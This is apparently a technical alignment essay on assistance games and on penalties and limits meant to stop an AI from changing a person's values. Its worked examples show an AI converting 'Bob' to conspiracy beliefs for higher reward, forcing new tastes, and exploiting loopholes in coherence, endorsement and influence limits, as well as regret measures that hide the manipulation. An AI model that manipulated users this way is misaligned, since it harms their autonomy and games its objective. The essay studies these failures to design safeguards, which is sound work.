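Armstrong's comparison of strawberries and heroin suggests that φ would have to take into account how a change in values came about. The person's values change in the same way in both cases, and banning all such changes wouldn't solve the problem, since Armstrong thinks it would also be wrong for an AI to stop people from ever acquiring new tastes. Shah concedes that assistance games can't yet handle this example.

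Armstrong warns that for a very powerful AI, arguing with someone and forcing them "might almost be the same thing". If the AI can predict exactly which words will win someone over, an argument may work as reliably as an injection. What the person ends up wanting matters as well as the method, because an AI could talk someone into trying heroin using only true statements about how good it feels.

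Suppose φ scores both the outcome and the method. Coming to love strawberries adds 5 points, heroin addiction subtracts 50, and any use of force subtracts 20.

| | By argument | By force |
|---|---|---|
| Strawberries | 5 | −15 |
| Heroin | −50 | −70 |

An assistant sure of this φ would recommend the strawberries but not heroin. But suppose it could give her a new taste worth 40 points, such as a love of exercise, and that arguing for it would succeed only one time in four. Arguing has an expected score of 10, while forcing the change on her scores 40 minus the penalty of 20, or 20, so the assistant uses force. A larger penalty would prevent this, but the size needed depends on everything else the assistant could gain.

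### How long a penalty protects Bob

Over five steps, a one-time penalty above 250 was enough to protect Bob under real-time reward. A longer game needs a larger one. If φ subtracts λ once when the AI gives him values he doesn't endorse, converting him over H steps scores

−100 + 100(H − 1) − λ = 100H − 200 − λ,

and doing nothing scores 10H. The AI therefore converts him unless λ is at least 90H − 200.

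| Number of steps | Penalty at which the AI is indifferent |
|---|---|
| 3 | 70 |
| 5 | 250 |
| 100 | 8,800 |
| 1,000 | 89,800 |

A designer who tested the system over five steps might choose a penalty of 300, which is enough for five steps but not for six. If each step is a day, even a penalty of 89,000 stops being enough in less than three years.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result that helps explain this. They consider a person with two possible sets of values, where only a particular action by the AI can change the first set into the second, and the change is irreversible. If the AI can earn a higher average reward in the long run by making the change than by avoiding it, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive over a long enough period, meaning that every optimal policy alters the course the person's values would otherwise have taken. Bob differs in that he recovers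 his natural values when the AI stops, but the arithmetic is similar. Converting him earns 100 per step instead of 10, while a single penalty reduces the average reward by only λ/H per step, which approaches zero as H grows.

Discounting the future limits the penalty required. With a discount factor γ and a penalty charged at the first step, the threshold is 90/(1 − γ) − 200 however long the game goes on. That is 8,800 if γ is 0.99 and 89,800 if it is 0.999. An AI that discounts the future heavily would need only a small penalty, but it could do harm in other ways. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, an AI that looks one step ahead always shows clickbait, because users lose trust only later, while an AI that plans further ahead avoids it.

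A better approach is to penalize Bob's AI at every step at which he holds values he doesn't endorse. A penalty of 90 per step cuts the reward for pleasing converted Bob from 100 to 10, which is no more than the AI gets by leaving him alone, so it never recovers the initial loss from converting him. But if converted Bob rated the content at 180 instead of 100, the penalty would have to rise to about 170. And if the AI assigns only a 50% probability to Bob not endorsing his new values, the expected penalty falls to 45, and over enough steps the AI converts him.

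The penalty again depends on which Bob's endorsement counts. The AI incurs none if converted Bob's counts, but if natural Bob's counts, it keeps incurring the penalty long after Bob has made the new values his own. At 150 per step, the penalty would eventually give the AI a reason to change him back against his will.

### Limits in place of penalties

A designer could make λ infinite, but then even a tiny chance of unendorsed change would outweigh any benefit, and the assistant might do nothing. *Constructive Alignment* instead uses meta-preferences to limit which policies the AI may choose. If converting Bob violates a limit, no reward over any number of steps can make up for it. Bob's safety then depends on which policies the limits exclude.

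The limit on conflict between a person's wants, goals, identity and values, which the paper calls inner coherence, is

Σ_t γ^t D_coh(v_t, s_t) ≤ ε_coh,

where D_coh measures how much these four layers of preference disagree about what to do, and s_t includes the person's beliefs as well as the state of the world. Alice has a conflict of this kind when she craves a burger and values her health. An assistant can reduce it by finding healthy food that she enjoys, or by soothing her worries until she no longer cares. Both lower the sum. The paper's own example is someone who works to support a family but whose long hours undermine family life, and it suggests revising the practical goal so that it serves the deeper commitment. But the formula counts only disagreement, so the deeper commitment can just as well be the one to give way. It can even favor a thorough conversion over a partial one.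 If the AI changes only Bob's immediate wants, they will go on clashing with his values. If it changes all four layers, the clash ends.

The limit on reflective endorsement has a similar weakness because it uses the person's final values. An assistant can meet it by doing what the person will approve of, or by turning them into someone who approves of what it did. In Bob's case, that change takes only one step.

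The paper also mentions requiring endorsement over a period instead of only at the end. Suppose we average dissatisfaction over all H steps, scoring natural Bob 1 and converted Bob 0. Bob has his natural values only at the first step, so the average is 1/H. A limit of 0.05 then prevents his conversion if H is 19 or less, but permits it if H is 20 or more. Averaging therefore has the same problem as the one-time penalty. Requiring endorsement at every step would always protect Bob, but it would also let tired Diana veto nudges that she would welcome an hour later.

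A limit on false beliefs protects Bob better. Under this limit, which the paper calls epistemic integrity, the expected error in any belief that shapes the person's preferences must not increase. If the conspiracy theories are false and Bob comes to believe them, the AI has broken the limit, even if he is grateful afterwards. But the limit applies only to matters of fact, so an assistant could still soothe Alice with true statements about how little harm one burger does.

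A fourth limit, on the amount of influence, compares the person's values with what they would have been under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ_t = d(E_π[v_t], E_π₀[v_t]).

Here d is a measure of distance. The limit applies both to each Δ_t and to their sum, so it restricts how fast values change as well as how far. But the formula compares expected values, so it can miss large changes. If 0 represents Bob's natural values and 1 his influenced ones, a policy with a 20% chance of converting him moves the expected value by only 0.2. A limit of 0.2 per step permits that policy if the total also stays within its limit. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out. If the AI is equally likely to push a political moderate to either extreme, the expected position stays in the middle and Δ_t is zero. Carroll and colleagues' constrained real-time reward avoids this by comparing the probabilities of whole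 value trajectories, but it also forbids influence that people would welcome.

Finally, when the AI is unsure what someone wants, it should preserve her ability to shape her own future, including what she comes to value. The paper describes this requirement only in words, without a formula, and leaves the measures, tolerances and baseline for others to choose. For a teaching system, it suggests a human tutor as the baseline. It warns against using no intervention as the baseline when someone is already on a harmful path, as in addiction.

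A designer could combine these limits with φ. The assistant would learn φ from Alice and use it to choose among the policies that the limits allow. Her own view would then determine whether it should encourage an interest in music or leave her as she is, and the limits would reduce the damage if it had learned the wrong φ. The designer would still have to set the limits and defend them to Alice if they ruled out a change she wanted.

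### What a guarantee for changing preferences covers

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that a person and an assistant can learn to cooperate well even though the person's preferences change. The two meet for T rounds. In each round the person has a preference v_t and takes an action, the assistant responds, and both receive a reward r between 0 and 1. The assistant sees the reward but not v_t. To measure success, the paper compares the players with the best pair of fixed rules that anyone could have chosen with hindsight. One rule, π_H, turns the person's preferences into actions, and the other, π_A, turns her actions into the assistant's responses. The shortfall is called assistance regret:

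α max_{π_H, π_A} Σ_t r(π_H, π_A; v_t) − Σ_t r_t.

The first sum is what the players would have earned with the best pair of rules, r_t is what they actually earned in round t, and α is the fraction of the best total that they aim for.

With α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, the paper gives fast algorithms whose regret grows roughly as T^(3/4). Ignoring constants and logarithms, average regret is 0.1 points per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.01 over 100 million, so the players' average reward approaches at least 63% of the best possible. If they agree beforehand on a code that lets the person announce a new policy through her actions, regret grows only as T^(1/2). No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which is an open question.

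The guarantee holds only if nature fixes all the preferences before the first round. If an adversary can choose each preference after seeing the earlier rounds, the players can lose a constant amount per round forever. With three possible preferences and two possible signals, the adversary can always find a preference that the players will communicate correctly at most half the time. The best fixed rules would have succeeded at least two-thirds of the time, so the players score at least a sixth of a point per round less than those rules would have.

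Neither result covers an assistant that influences preferences itself. The adversary chooses preferences that are hard to satisfy, whereas an assistant rewarded for satisfying people would steer them toward preferences that are easy to satisfy. Regret also gives a misleading picture of such an assistant. Suppose an AI converts Bob and keeps him converted for 100 steps. He has his natural values at the first step and his influenced values at the other 99. Given those values, the best rule would have been to do nothing at first and then show him the content every time, for a total of

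10 + 99 × 100 = 9,910.

The AI earned −100 + 99 × 100 = 9,800. Its regret is 110, all from the first step, and would still be 110 after a million steps. By this measure the conversion looks almost perfect, because the comparison takes Bob's new values as given and leaves out what he would have wanted without the AI.

The game with φ would need a different theorem because it is one long interaction in which φ stays the same while the state and the person's values change. The paper lists long interactions under a fixed preference as an open problem.

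### The cost of planning over whole histories

Even with the right φ, the assistant has to find a policy that scores highly under it, which is much harder when every history counts as a separate state. Suppose the world has 10 states, Alice has three possible sets of values, and she and the assistant have four actions each. Each step then adds one of 10 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 480 combinations to the history, so after 10 steps there are about 6.5 × 10²⁶ possible histories. If φ depended only on the current state and values, the assistant would have 30 situations to plan for at each step.

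The assistant also has to plan for what it will learn about φ. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out that in an assistance game, how the assistant updates its belief depends on the person's entire policy, not only on the action it sees. To interpret Alice's request for a salad, the assistant needs to know what she would have done under every other φ. If she chooses her actions partly to teach the assistant, what she would have done also depends on how she expects it to respond.

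Even when nobody has to remember anything, a single round of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' game with 10 possible preferences and five actions for each player has 5¹⁰ × 5⁵ pairs of rules, or about 30 billion. The researchers' algorithms don't have to check every pair, because each new response that the assistant makes available adds less than it would have added to a smaller set. An arbitrary ranking of histories need not have this structure.

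An assistant can cope with many possible goals if it can observe its progress. Laidlaw and colleagues' building assistant handled about 10^400 possible houses, and it could judge its progress from the blocks already in place. An assistant can't judge its progress with Alice from her current values alone, because they don't show how she came to hold them.

A designer can shorten the record by keeping only the facts about the past that φ depends on. Each yes-or-no fact can double the number of situations, so adding 20 of them to the 30 pairs of states and values can give about 31 million. That may be manageable, but it gives the designer a reason to leave facts out, especially those that are hard to observe, such as whether Alice understood what she was agreeing to or whether the assistant wore her down. If the record leaves out how her values changed, the assistant will plan as if persuading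 her and wearing her down were the same, even if they rank far apart under her φ.
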